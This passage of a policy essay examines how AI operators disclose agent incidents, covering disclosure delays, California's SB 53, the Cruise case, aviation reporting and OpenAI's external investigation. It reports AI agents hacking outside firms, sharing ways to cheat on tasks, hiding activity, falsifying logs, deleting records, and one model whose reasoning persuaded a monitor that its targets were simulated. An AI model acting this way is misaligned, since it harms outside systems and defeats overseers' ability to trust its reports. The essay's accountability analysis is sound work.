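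The dates for OpenAI and Meta are partly inferred. An Irregular spokesperson told reporters asking about Google that Irregular had contacted "all relevant labs" in late July, which presumably include OpenAI and Meta. Griffin and Metz confirm in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of its case from Irregular, but they give no date.

Agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German wiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. A group of outside researchers found the edits in late August. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story, cites two people who said OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that the two events were unrelated,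 so the wiki would not have belonged in its Hugging Face report, but this does not explain why OpenAI published nothing separately. According to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), the company has since admitted that its incident reporting needs to improve.

The operators that published first have shorter lags than those that waited for someone else to publish, but this partly follows from how the comparison groups them. If Google had announced its incidents in August, the *Journal* could not have revealed them. The table also cannot include incidents that nobody has revealed.

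### What Transluce found on government websites

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI incidents without an operator's help. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research group, searched the public records of two web services that agents had used to fetch pages. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces rogue agent activity back to at least March 6, about two months before the previously known incidents.

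A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026) described agents that made more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website on June 17, including one crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack it. Agents also aggressively sought public data on other federal and state sites, sometimes against the sites' rules. Cable and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining anything that was not already public.

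The researchers' evidence about who ran the agents is good but incomplete. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those matched one question in a published test of web research, so someone was probably evaluating a model. The tag suggests it was OpenAI, though anyone could have added it. The researchers do not confidently attribute the failed attempts on Canada's national archive to OpenAI.

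Transluce told the department on September 25. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had used websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed an Associated Press report. OpenAI said it had found no break-in or access to private information at the SEC. Transluce could see the requests but not the instructions behind them. OpenAI has those instructions, so it could determine which of the remaining requests came from its agents.

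### Which reasons for withholding hold up

An unpatched vulnerability is the strongest reason to delay publication, because anyone who reads about it might exploit it. But it only justifies withholding the details an attacker would need. On July 21 OpenAI told the public that its models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw, without naming the affected product. It named the product a week later, and the manufacturer, JFrog, confirmed that it had fixed the flaw.

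Personal data is a good reason to redact a report, but not to delay it for longer than the redaction takes. The same is true of a victim's name if the victim wants to stay anonymous. Transcripts of long runs are harder to redact, and Anthropic withheld most of its own to protect the organisations involved. That was reasonable, but it does not explain every gap in what Anthropic published. In July Anthropic wrote that one model had reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic later wrote in its assessment that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If Anthropic knew about the deletion in July, it could have reported it then without identifying anyone.

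Trade secrets also justify redaction but not delay. Training methods may be secret, but the date of an incident and the number of organisations affected are not. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows developers to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the safety documents they must publish. It requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years. The rule does not cover voluntary accounts of incidents, but it is a useful standard that operators could follow there too. Operators can also describe a secret model in general terms. Anthropic called one of its models an internal research model "roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capabilities", which gives readers most of the information they need.

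Legal liability does not justify silence, because that silence protects only the operator, and may not protect it well, since the logs still exist. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face breach, and Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has opened an investigation. Lawyers can reasonably insist that the company publish only what it can support. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This gives some protection to an early account that states what is still uncertain. A police request to wait, however, can justify a delay with an end date.

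An unfinished investigation justifies delaying the explanation of an incident, but not the announcement that it happened. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents and later blamed some of its mistakes on that haste. The mistakes mattered because its explanation was favourable to the company and spread quickly. A week later, Hamit's article on Meta stated as fact that Claude had believed the real targets were part of the exercise. If Anthropic had published the dates, models and effects in July and left the cause open, it would have had much less to correct.

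Google's own reason was that the model had done no damage and had stopped when it discovered the mistake. It compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its systems. But a company that runs a bug bounty invites people in and sets the rules, and Gemini had no such invitation. Google's better defence is that it had informed the three companies and federal authorities, and that Anthropic had already made Irregular's error public. Even so, for six weeks the public knew of only three of the four developers affected by that error, so people had incomplete information when judging how far to trust Irregular's tests or the developers' supervision of them.

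The purchasing company could have applied these distinctions to the agent's first unauthorised change in a public statement like this one.

> **Tuesday, March 24**
> On March 18 an AI agent in our purchasing office entered a supplier's scheduling system without permission and moved another customer's delivery back by three days. The supplier restored the date that evening. We know of no harm. The agent uses a model we have not released. It had drafted a similar request on March 2 and sent one on March 12, and we did not act on either. We have suspended every agent that uses the model. We do not yet know why the agent did this. We are not naming the supplier, at its request, and we will not describe how the agent got in until the supplier has closed that route. We will publish what we have learned by April 24, even if the investigation is unfinished.

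### Coordinated disclosure

In software security, coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the established compromise between secrecy and publication. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication, so that the maker can repair the flaw and users can install the repair before the details come out. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days for a repair and up to 30 more for users to update. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days for the repair. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports for many companies, normally allows 45 days. OpenAI followed this pattern with JFrog, reporting the flaw on July 6 and naming the product publicly 22 days later.

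*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending the practice to flaws in general-purpose AI systems. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for how researchers may test. It also recommends that developers run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with a safe harbour that protects good-faith researchers from legal action. Finally, it proposes a shared system for sending each report to everyone it may concern, because a technique that works against one company's model often works against another's.

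After the Irregular error, a coordinator in such a system could have set one date for all four developers to make their incidents public. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and Irregular says it had notified the developers by the end of the month. But the four developers' incidents became public on four different dates spread over 50 days, two of them only after journalists had found out.

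Flaws in a model's behaviour fit the practice less well than flaws in software, because the maker may never fully fix them. Anthropic built a simulated test based on its incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did comparable things in about 30% of runs. The flaw had become less frequent but was not fixed, and a developer that waited for a complete fix might never publish. A deadline is therefore more important for AI models than for software.

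Often, no outside finder is there to enforce a deadline either. When an operator discovers its own agent's intrusion, it is the finder, the maker and the party at fault. It could commit in advance to publishing a basic account within 30 days of learning that its agent had entered someone else's system. Under that rule, Google would have published by August 30. Outside finders do not always share their findings with the operator before publishing. OpenAI complained that Reuters and the wiki researchers had refused to show it their report before publication. Sharing it might have prevented errors, but the researchers had less reason to wait than someone who finds an unpatched flaw. OpenAI also reportedly knew about the edits already.

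### Whether the public should see reports filed with the state

California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from public records requests, including reports that members of the public file about a developer. It also exempts developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally and employees' reports under its whistleblower rules. New York has a similar exemption for reports to its own office.

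The California Legislature explained in the law that it kept the reports confidential because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". That is plausible for a report filed within days, when the weakness may not yet be fixed. Confidentiality may also make the reports more candid, because a developer that expects rivals and plaintiffs to read its report will have lawyers cut it to the four items the form requires. The state can still pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

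One argument against the exemption is that it continues after the response to an incident has ended. Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether developers obey the law. Only the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, and researchers who might notice a missing report have no list to check. If developers file three reports in a year, the public will learn almost nothing from the state's anonymised total, but adding any detail might identify a developer.

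These arguments mostly concern different periods, so the state could act on both. It could publish the number of reports every month, then release each report a year after the incident ended, with personal data, trade secrets and any unfixed weaknesses removed. Developers would lose some confidentiality, and some might write less in their reports. But they would have a year to publish their own accounts first, and the exemption does not prevent them from doing that now.

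### A checklist for reading a published account

- When did the event begin, when did the operator learn of it, when did it tell those affected, and when did it publish? If one of the four dates is missing, readers cannot tell where the delay occurred.
- Which models were involved, and can customers use them? For an unreleased model, a comparison with a released one is enough.
- Which safeguards were on? Anthropic's models ran without the filters it puts on released models, and it says those filters would have blocked the three main incidents. It also tested a newer monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's own reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated.
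- Had anyone seen earlier signs, and what did they decide? An account that starts with the alert that led to the discovery may leave out earlier ones that staff dismissed.
- What did the agent read, change or delete? "Gained access" can mean any of these.
- How many records did the operator search, and how did it choose them? "We found three incidents" means little without this, as Anthropic's fourth incident showed.
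- Which statements describe what the model did, and which describe what it believed or intended? The second kind needs a transcript or an experiment behind it.
- What did the operator remove, for what reason, and who made the decision? A victim that asks for anonymity has a better claim than an operator that removes its own mistakes. Redactions deserve more trust if someone independent has read the full version and was free to object.

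## Why operators stay silent, and what makes them report

Readers of a published account with missing dates at least learn that something happened. Many incidents are never published, because someone inside the operator decides to keep quiet or because nobody examines the event. The reasons differ between the employee who sees the event, the team responsible for the system, and the company.

### Who stays silent, and why

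The employee who found the purchasing agent's draft message had little to gain from reporting it. If the message was harmless, the report would waste colleagues' time and hold up orders. If it was serious, someone might ask why the employee had given the agent access to email.

The team preparing the agent's model for release on March 30 had a deadline to meet. An investigation would certainly take up the team's time, while the harm it might prevent was uncertain and would probably fall on another company. Such a team can avoid an investigation without lying, by choosing the most convenient explanation that the evidence allows.

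The company may stay silent because its rivals have disclosed nothing, investors may sell their shares, and opponents in court will quote whatever it publishes. Fines target the company, but they do little to encourage employees to report anomalies unless managers make reporting safe. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want to hear about anomalies and still receive no reports.

Silence also has different causes. In concealment, someone knows that an event matters and keeps it from people who should hear of it. In honest dismissal, staff look at the event and accept a wrong explanation, as NASA's managers did when they normalised deviance. Sometimes nobody looks at the event. Outsiders see only that there is no report, but the company's records can reveal the cause. Messages show what people believed, triage notes which explanation they accepted, and search histories whether anyone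 opened the logs.

The reason an operator stays silent matters because a penalty for not reporting deters only people who think they have something to report. It will not persuade a manager who believes an event was harmless to report it, and it may encourage a company to stop looking for incidents.

### When silence pays

Let C be the cost of disclosing an event now, q the chance that it comes out later if the company says nothing, and P the penalty that silence adds, such as a fine or lost trust. If the event does come out, the company pays both C and P. On average, then, silence pays when

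C > q × (C + P)

Suppose the purchasing company has an annual turnover of $10 billion. It expects disclosure to cost $20 million in cancelled orders, a delayed model release and lawyers' fees, and it estimates a 25% chance of later exposure.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. In New York, from January 1, 2027, the fine can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table assumes the maximum fine each time and treats a euro as a dollar.

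| Penalty for silence | P | Average cost of silence | Silence stops paying when exposure is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or New York's first fine | $1 million | $5.25 million | 95% |
| New York's later fine | $3 million | $5.75 million | 87% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $300 million | $80 million | 6% |
| A $1 million fine and $200 million in lost business | $201 million | $55.25 million | 9% |

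If California's fine were the only penalty, the company would gain by staying silent unless it thought exposure almost certain. The EU's maximum fine reverses that. For a company whose revenue in every quarter of a year matched Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. But the Commission does not have to impose the maximum, and a company may expect to argue that the AI Act did not cover an unreleased model. For a provider with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, and the threshold in the last column would be 57%.

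The last row shows why lost trust usually matters more than a state fine. Its $200 million figure is invented but realistic, since Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the shareholders' lawsuit over the Google+ fault.

The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know. If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing the event, the chance that it comes out is about 5% with five people and 63% with a hundred. In five of the eight cases from 2026 compared earlier, someone outside the operator revealed at least part of the story first. Five in eight is not an estimate of q, however, because the comparison leaves out incidents that stayed secret.

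Exposure can also take a long time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. By then, the manager who kept quiet may have shipped the product and changed jobs.

### What the inequality leaves out

When a company decides whether to report an incident, it counts outsiders' losses only if they lead to lawsuits or lost sales. It ignores the supplier's wasted evening, and it counts the patients' illness only as the cost of a settlement. A company can therefore calculate its own costs correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else.

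The calculation also treats the company as one person. A manager whose bonus depends on the March release bears much of C, while shareholders bear most of P. The value of q also varies between events, because an investigation into one hidden incident often turns up others. Each new incident a company hides therefore increases the risk that its earlier ones will be exposed.

Delaware's courts also do not allow directors to break the law for profit, so a board that adopted this reasoning in its minutes would create evidence against itself.

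Finally, the inequality assumes that someone weighs the consequences. In the best-documented case of a company omitting the worst fact about an AI system's accident, that fact was so likely to come out that withholding it could not have been worthwhile.

### What Cruise told regulators

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching around 7 mph. She survived.

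The fullest account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Stanford CIS (2024), a law school centre, noted other limitations, including that some staff were unavailable, partly because Cruise had laid them off.

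An engineer described the dragging in a message at 3:45 the next morning. Staff discussed it at two leadership meetings before 8 a.m., which 109 people attended in total. It was described as "the biggest issue" in notes from a meeting to prepare for one briefing. Cruise then briefed officials throughout the day.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on October 3 | How the audience learned of the dragging |
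|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that stopped at the impact | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, over a poor connection | Another agency mentioned it |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | By telephone, that the car stopped at once | Cruise gave a full account on October 19 |
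| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | They saw it and asked questions |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the taxi hit her | Not from Cruise's briefings |

Cruise's staff did not bring up the dragging in any of these meetings. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions, but officials who could not see the dragging had no reason to ask about it. Senior staff were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. During the night, the chief executive had made a four-second clip that showed only the other car hitting the pedestrian, though there is no evidence that regulators saw it.

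The CPUC records in its order that Cruise's caller left out the dragging. Whether he offered a video remains in dispute. A CPUC analyst swore that he did not offer her one, but Cruise says he did, and its internal messages support him. Even if he did, what he said about the car stopping was incomplete.

The written reports contained the same omission. NHTSA asks on its form for a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted Cruise's one-day report said he did not know about the dragging. His reviewers changed some of the wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Before the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied that there were none, referring to her medical condition, and the paralegal filed the same narrative again. Cruise's procedure required a supervisor's approval to change the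 report but not to leave it unchanged, so staying silent was easier even for someone with no reason to hide anything.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* confirms that Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the accident. GM had pressed for the correction. A Cruise lawyer had thought it unnecessary because the company was about to describe the dragging in a recall notice.

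### What the omission cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on October 24, 2023, and the company then stopped driverless operations across the United States. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise later offered to pay the CPUC $75,000 for withholding information. After a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay more, Cruise agreed to the maximum of $112,500, which is $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld the information. In September 2024, Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and two years of extra reporting. It also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four.

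In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors will drop the case if the company meets the conditions of a three-year agreement. The three penalties total $2,112,500.

The other consequences were much larger. Fortune (2024) reports that GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition. Not all of these losses came from the omission, because the accident would have damaged Cruise even if the company had described it fully. But Quinn Emanuel called the DMV's suspension a "self-inflicted wound", and the DMV based that suspension partly on Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging.

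The official documents differ on whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish intent, although two senior employees seemed relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

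Neither document settles the question. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, and companies sometimes accept charges to avoid a trial. Cruise also gave NHTSA the full video within hours, which makes it less likely that the company meant to hide what the video showed. Some staff may have hoped nobody would ask, while others believed they had already disclosed everything.

In the inequality, q was close to 100%, because more than 100 employees had been told, city officials had watched the video, and NHTSA had a copy. Anyone who worked through the inequality would have disclosed the dragging that morning. A higher fine might not have changed much, because no one at Cruise was responsible for making sure that every regulator heard the same complete account.

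### Rewards for not looking, and penalties for volunteering

In California and under the EU's Code, the reporting deadline starts only once the company knows about an event, so a company cannot miss the deadline for an event it never finds. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 18 of the 20 seriously unauthorised tasks a month. A cheap monitor that caught 10% would find two. If all 20 were reportable, the company with the better monitor would file 18 reports and the company with the cheap one would file two. Both would have obeyed the reporting rule, but an official who compared the totals would worry about the company with the better monitor.

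Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment reveals, and no rule sets a minimum standard for assessments, it benefits from doing them badly or skipping them. They propose minimum requirements and regular reports that do not depend on a particular discovery. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, which would at least let someone else examine it later.

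Crash reporting for self-driving cars is a partial model for reporting AI incidents. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report collisions, so Abraham and colleagues could use those reports as a benchmark for incidents found in the press. But other AI incidents can be harder to notice than a car crash. Two of the three organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed anything.

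Arnold and Llerena predicted in July 2026 that companies that volunteer information would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Events since then partly support this. The European Commission's known requests for information went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both published accounts of their incidents. OpenAI's case is weak evidence, because its breach was unusually serious and would have drawn attention anyway.

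Anthropic and Google make a better comparison, since an error by the same testing company led to both incidents. In the weeks between Anthropic's public account and Google's, officials who relied on such accounts had questions only for Anthropic. Google had told US federal authorities, but it still avoided several weeks of public criticism.

A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by asking every company the same question. When one developer reports an error by a shared contractor, the regulator can ask all of that contractor's clients to search their logs. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that finding more problems does not automatically make one company look worse.

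### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the FAA pays for it. Analysts remove identifying details from the reports, then send out warnings about hazards.

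A pilot who reports within ten days of breaking a rule can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot became aware of it or should have, so a pilot cannot extend the deadline by paying less attention. California's rule lacks this protection.

The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Despite these limits, people have filed more than two million reports since 1976, with about 100,000 a year recently.

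These numbers show that people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient and have something to gain, but not how many mistakes they keep to themselves. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Nobody blames a pilot for hitting a bird, though, so that figure is weak evidence of how often people report errors that embarrass them.

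The effect of confidential reporting on safety is also hard to measure. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but over the same period airlines got better engines, collision-warning equipment and training. No comparable country ran the same air system without confidential reports, so researchers cannot separate the reports' effect from that of the other improvements.

An AI version would need changes. Immunity is valuable to pilots because they can lose their licences, whereas an AI engineer is more likely to fear retaliation from an employer or breaching a confidentiality agreement. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because anyone who follows the field could identify the developer from a report about hundreds of agents attacking another company. A neutral body could still collect reports from engineers at several companies about smaller events, such as a model altering a log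 or trying a blocked connection.

Wei and Heim suggest that learning from incidents and punishing them may need separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, alongside its enforcement powers. AI regulators could likewise run a confidential channel for small failures and enforce a separate legal duty to report serious ones.

### Whistleblower protection in SB 53

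Whistleblower rules work partly by raising the chance of exposure. Bommasani and colleagues recommended clear protections, and the legislature included some in SB 53.

The law forbids frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, for example by hiding a reportable incident.

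Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates and tell officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of information that managers do not control, although three months is a long time to wait for a report about an agent that is still running.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The purchasing employee who found the draft message and an outside contractor, such as the one at Cruise who photographed the scene and saw traces of the dragging, would probably not qualify. Other California laws protect employees who report suspected lawbreaking more generally, but an unexplained message usually breaks no law.

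The SB 53 protection does not cover talking to journalists either. Yet two people who spoke to Reuters provided the only public evidence that OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks. It is too early to say whether employees will use the official routes instead, and the attorney general's anonymised annual reports on them do not begin until 2027.

### Safe harbours and India's database

Safe harbours make reporting less risky by shielding companies from some penalties if they come forward promptly and in good faith. GovAI recommends testing them for candid, early reports, and Australia plans some protection of this kind.

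How much safe harbours help depends on what they cover. Suppose the purchasing company's $20 million disclosure cost includes an expected $1 million fine for the incident itself. A safe harbour that removed the fine would cut that cost to $19 million. With California's $1 million penalty for silence, the company would still gain by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure was more than about 90%, compared with 95% without the safe harbour. If the safe harbour also kept the report from being used in lawsuits, saving another $10 million, the threshold would fall to 43%.

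The second version is more effective but takes evidence away from people the agent harmed. A compromise would bar them from using the report but let them obtain the underlying logs. Because that would save the company less money, the company would have less reason to report.

Critics can fairly object that safe harbours excuse negligence, since a company might supervise its agents carelessly if it knew that a quick report would cancel the fine. Limiting protection to prompt and complete reports answers part of this objection. A complete report would have to mean one that included everything the company knew at the time, with corrections as it learned more. Otherwise, companies would wait until they had finished investigating. Like aviation's immunity, the protection could also exclude deliberate acts and repeated violations. The company should still have to compensate victims.

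Under those conditions, Cruise's one-day report would not have qualified, because it left out the most important fact. OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have been too late, since it came at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. The purchasing company could have qualified by reporting the first changed date on March 18. If it had then left the agent running until patients fell ill, the earlier report would not have excused the second change.

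Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, publishing the Quinn Emanuel report and removing the employees responsible. But Cruise offered to cooperate after learning that the government had opened an investigation. Leniency at that stage encourages companies to help investigators but gives them little reason to report before anyone asks.

India plans a national AI incident database that it will not use to penalise those who report. This may bring in accounts of small failures that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. But it removes only the risk of government penalties for reporting, and a company that fears customers' reactions or lawsuits still has a reason to stay silent. A voluntary database also adds no penalty for silence.

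Voluntary arrangements are common outside the countries that build the most advanced models. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law. India's database will be easier to judge after a few years, but a rising number of reports would not be enough to show success. Officials would also need to check whether the database already included incidents later revealed by journalists, victims or researchers.

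## Investigating incidents and sharing what was learned

A report does little good until someone uses it to find out why the event happened, check that the operator has fixed the causes, and warn other operators that may have the same fault. India's planned database could collect many candid reports and still prevent no incidents if nobody investigated them.

### From preserved records to follow-up

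Under the federal practices of October 2026, as Hoefer summarises them, operators should preserve evidence. They should also reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. The purchasing company, which promised to publish its findings by April 24, could do this as follows.

Staff copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the model to a place the agent cannot alter. They also ask the supplier for its log. The security executive who wrote in TechRadar recommends this kind of cross-check because the log of the system an agent entered is better evidence than the agent's own account.

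Investigators then build a timeline of what the agent did and what each member of staff knew at the time. Suppose they find that on February 23, a week before the agent drafted its first message, a manager had told it to get every order delivered as early as possible, and that nobody had connected this instruction with the case.

To test whether this instruction was the technical cause, investigators rerun the recorded tasks in a closed copy of the system. With the instruction in place, the agent tries to delay another customer's delivery in 10% of reruns. The manager rewords the instruction, and the next 20 reruns are clean. This is weak evidence that the rewording worked, because 20 clean reruns would occur about 12% of the time (0.9^20) even if the new wording had changed nothing. It takes 44 clean reruns to bring that chance below 1%.

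The instruction explains when the trouble started, but a human buyer given the same instruction would probably not have touched another customer's order. The model's training may explain the rest. In July 2026, METR proposed that investigators should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced a model's misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators could test this by removing parts of the training data and comparing the results. A company that had licensed its model from a developer would need the developer's help.

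Investigators also need to find the organisational causes, the reasons people did not prevent the event or stop it sooner. In this case, the manager had not told the log reviewers about the new instruction, and whoever dismissed the draft message did not have to show any evidence. If the company only disciplined that person, the next one would be in the same position. Each cause needs its own fix and a later check that the fix has lasted.

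| Cause | Corrective action | Follow-up in July |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to get the earliest delivery | Reword it and rule out contact about other customers' orders | Rerun the recorded tasks on the current model |
| A supplier's password in a mailbox the agent could read | Supplier closes the account | Search the mailbox for other passwords |
| Log readers not told about new instructions | Managers record every change in the log | Compare ten recent changes with the log |
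| Draft message dismissed without evidence | A named owner must attach evidence before closing a case | Reopen 20 closed cases and look for the evidence |

Under the federal practices, agents should resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA. Operators can easily skip the follow-up, because by July the agent is working again and everyone has turned to other work. Someone outside the purchasing office should do the follow-up.

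Other operators need only a small part of the findings. From a short notice, they could learn that an instruction to speed up deliveries led an agent to interfere with other customers' orders, and that they should search their logs for messages about orders that are not theirs. The notice would not have to name the supplier. American operators can send such information voluntarily to centres at NIST and the NSA, and NIST plans a group in which organisations will share lessons, according to MeriTalk. Hoefer argues that with enough reports, officials could see which failures recur, and which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. He also warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors can learn from a candid report what a company knew and when, which is one reason for the safe harbours discussed earlier.

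### Six days at OpenAI

In the example, the company investigates itself, so outsiders have to trust that it asked the difficult questions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms they worked under in enough detail for readers to judge how independent the inquiry was.

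The agreement of July 29 gave the investigators two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month, after they pointed out gaps in the records. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. That scope left out the message boards that agents had used since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

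The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine:

- whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
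- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how far the security breach went;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The inquiry therefore covered the timeline and part of the technical cause, and left the organisational causes, corrective action and follow-up to OpenAI. The agreed dates included June 27, when on-call staff advised letting the test run continue, but the agreed questions did not cover that advice.

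OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. To check whether OpenAI had left out important transcripts, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their set of transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

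The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The federal practices published two months later recommend cross-checking with a model from a different family.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report, and removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that they were not allowed to disclose, and they wrote that it had not.

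METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. More concerning, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that knowing their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider whether other developers would let them in.

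Critics objected to the terms soon after publication. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises OpenAI for dictating them and confining the inquiry to one week of a two-month episode. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, calls the result "not exactly a complete study" in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR's own proposal supports the critics. It estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and asked to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

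But METR had also written that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner, and this one did. It established that logs had been falsified, which strengthened the case for a report in California. The investigators also got more complete records by asking for them. Nobody in the United States had used a legal power to send in investigators, so the realistic alternative in August was to rely on OpenAI's account alone. The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of whether OpenAI's repairs work, because the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

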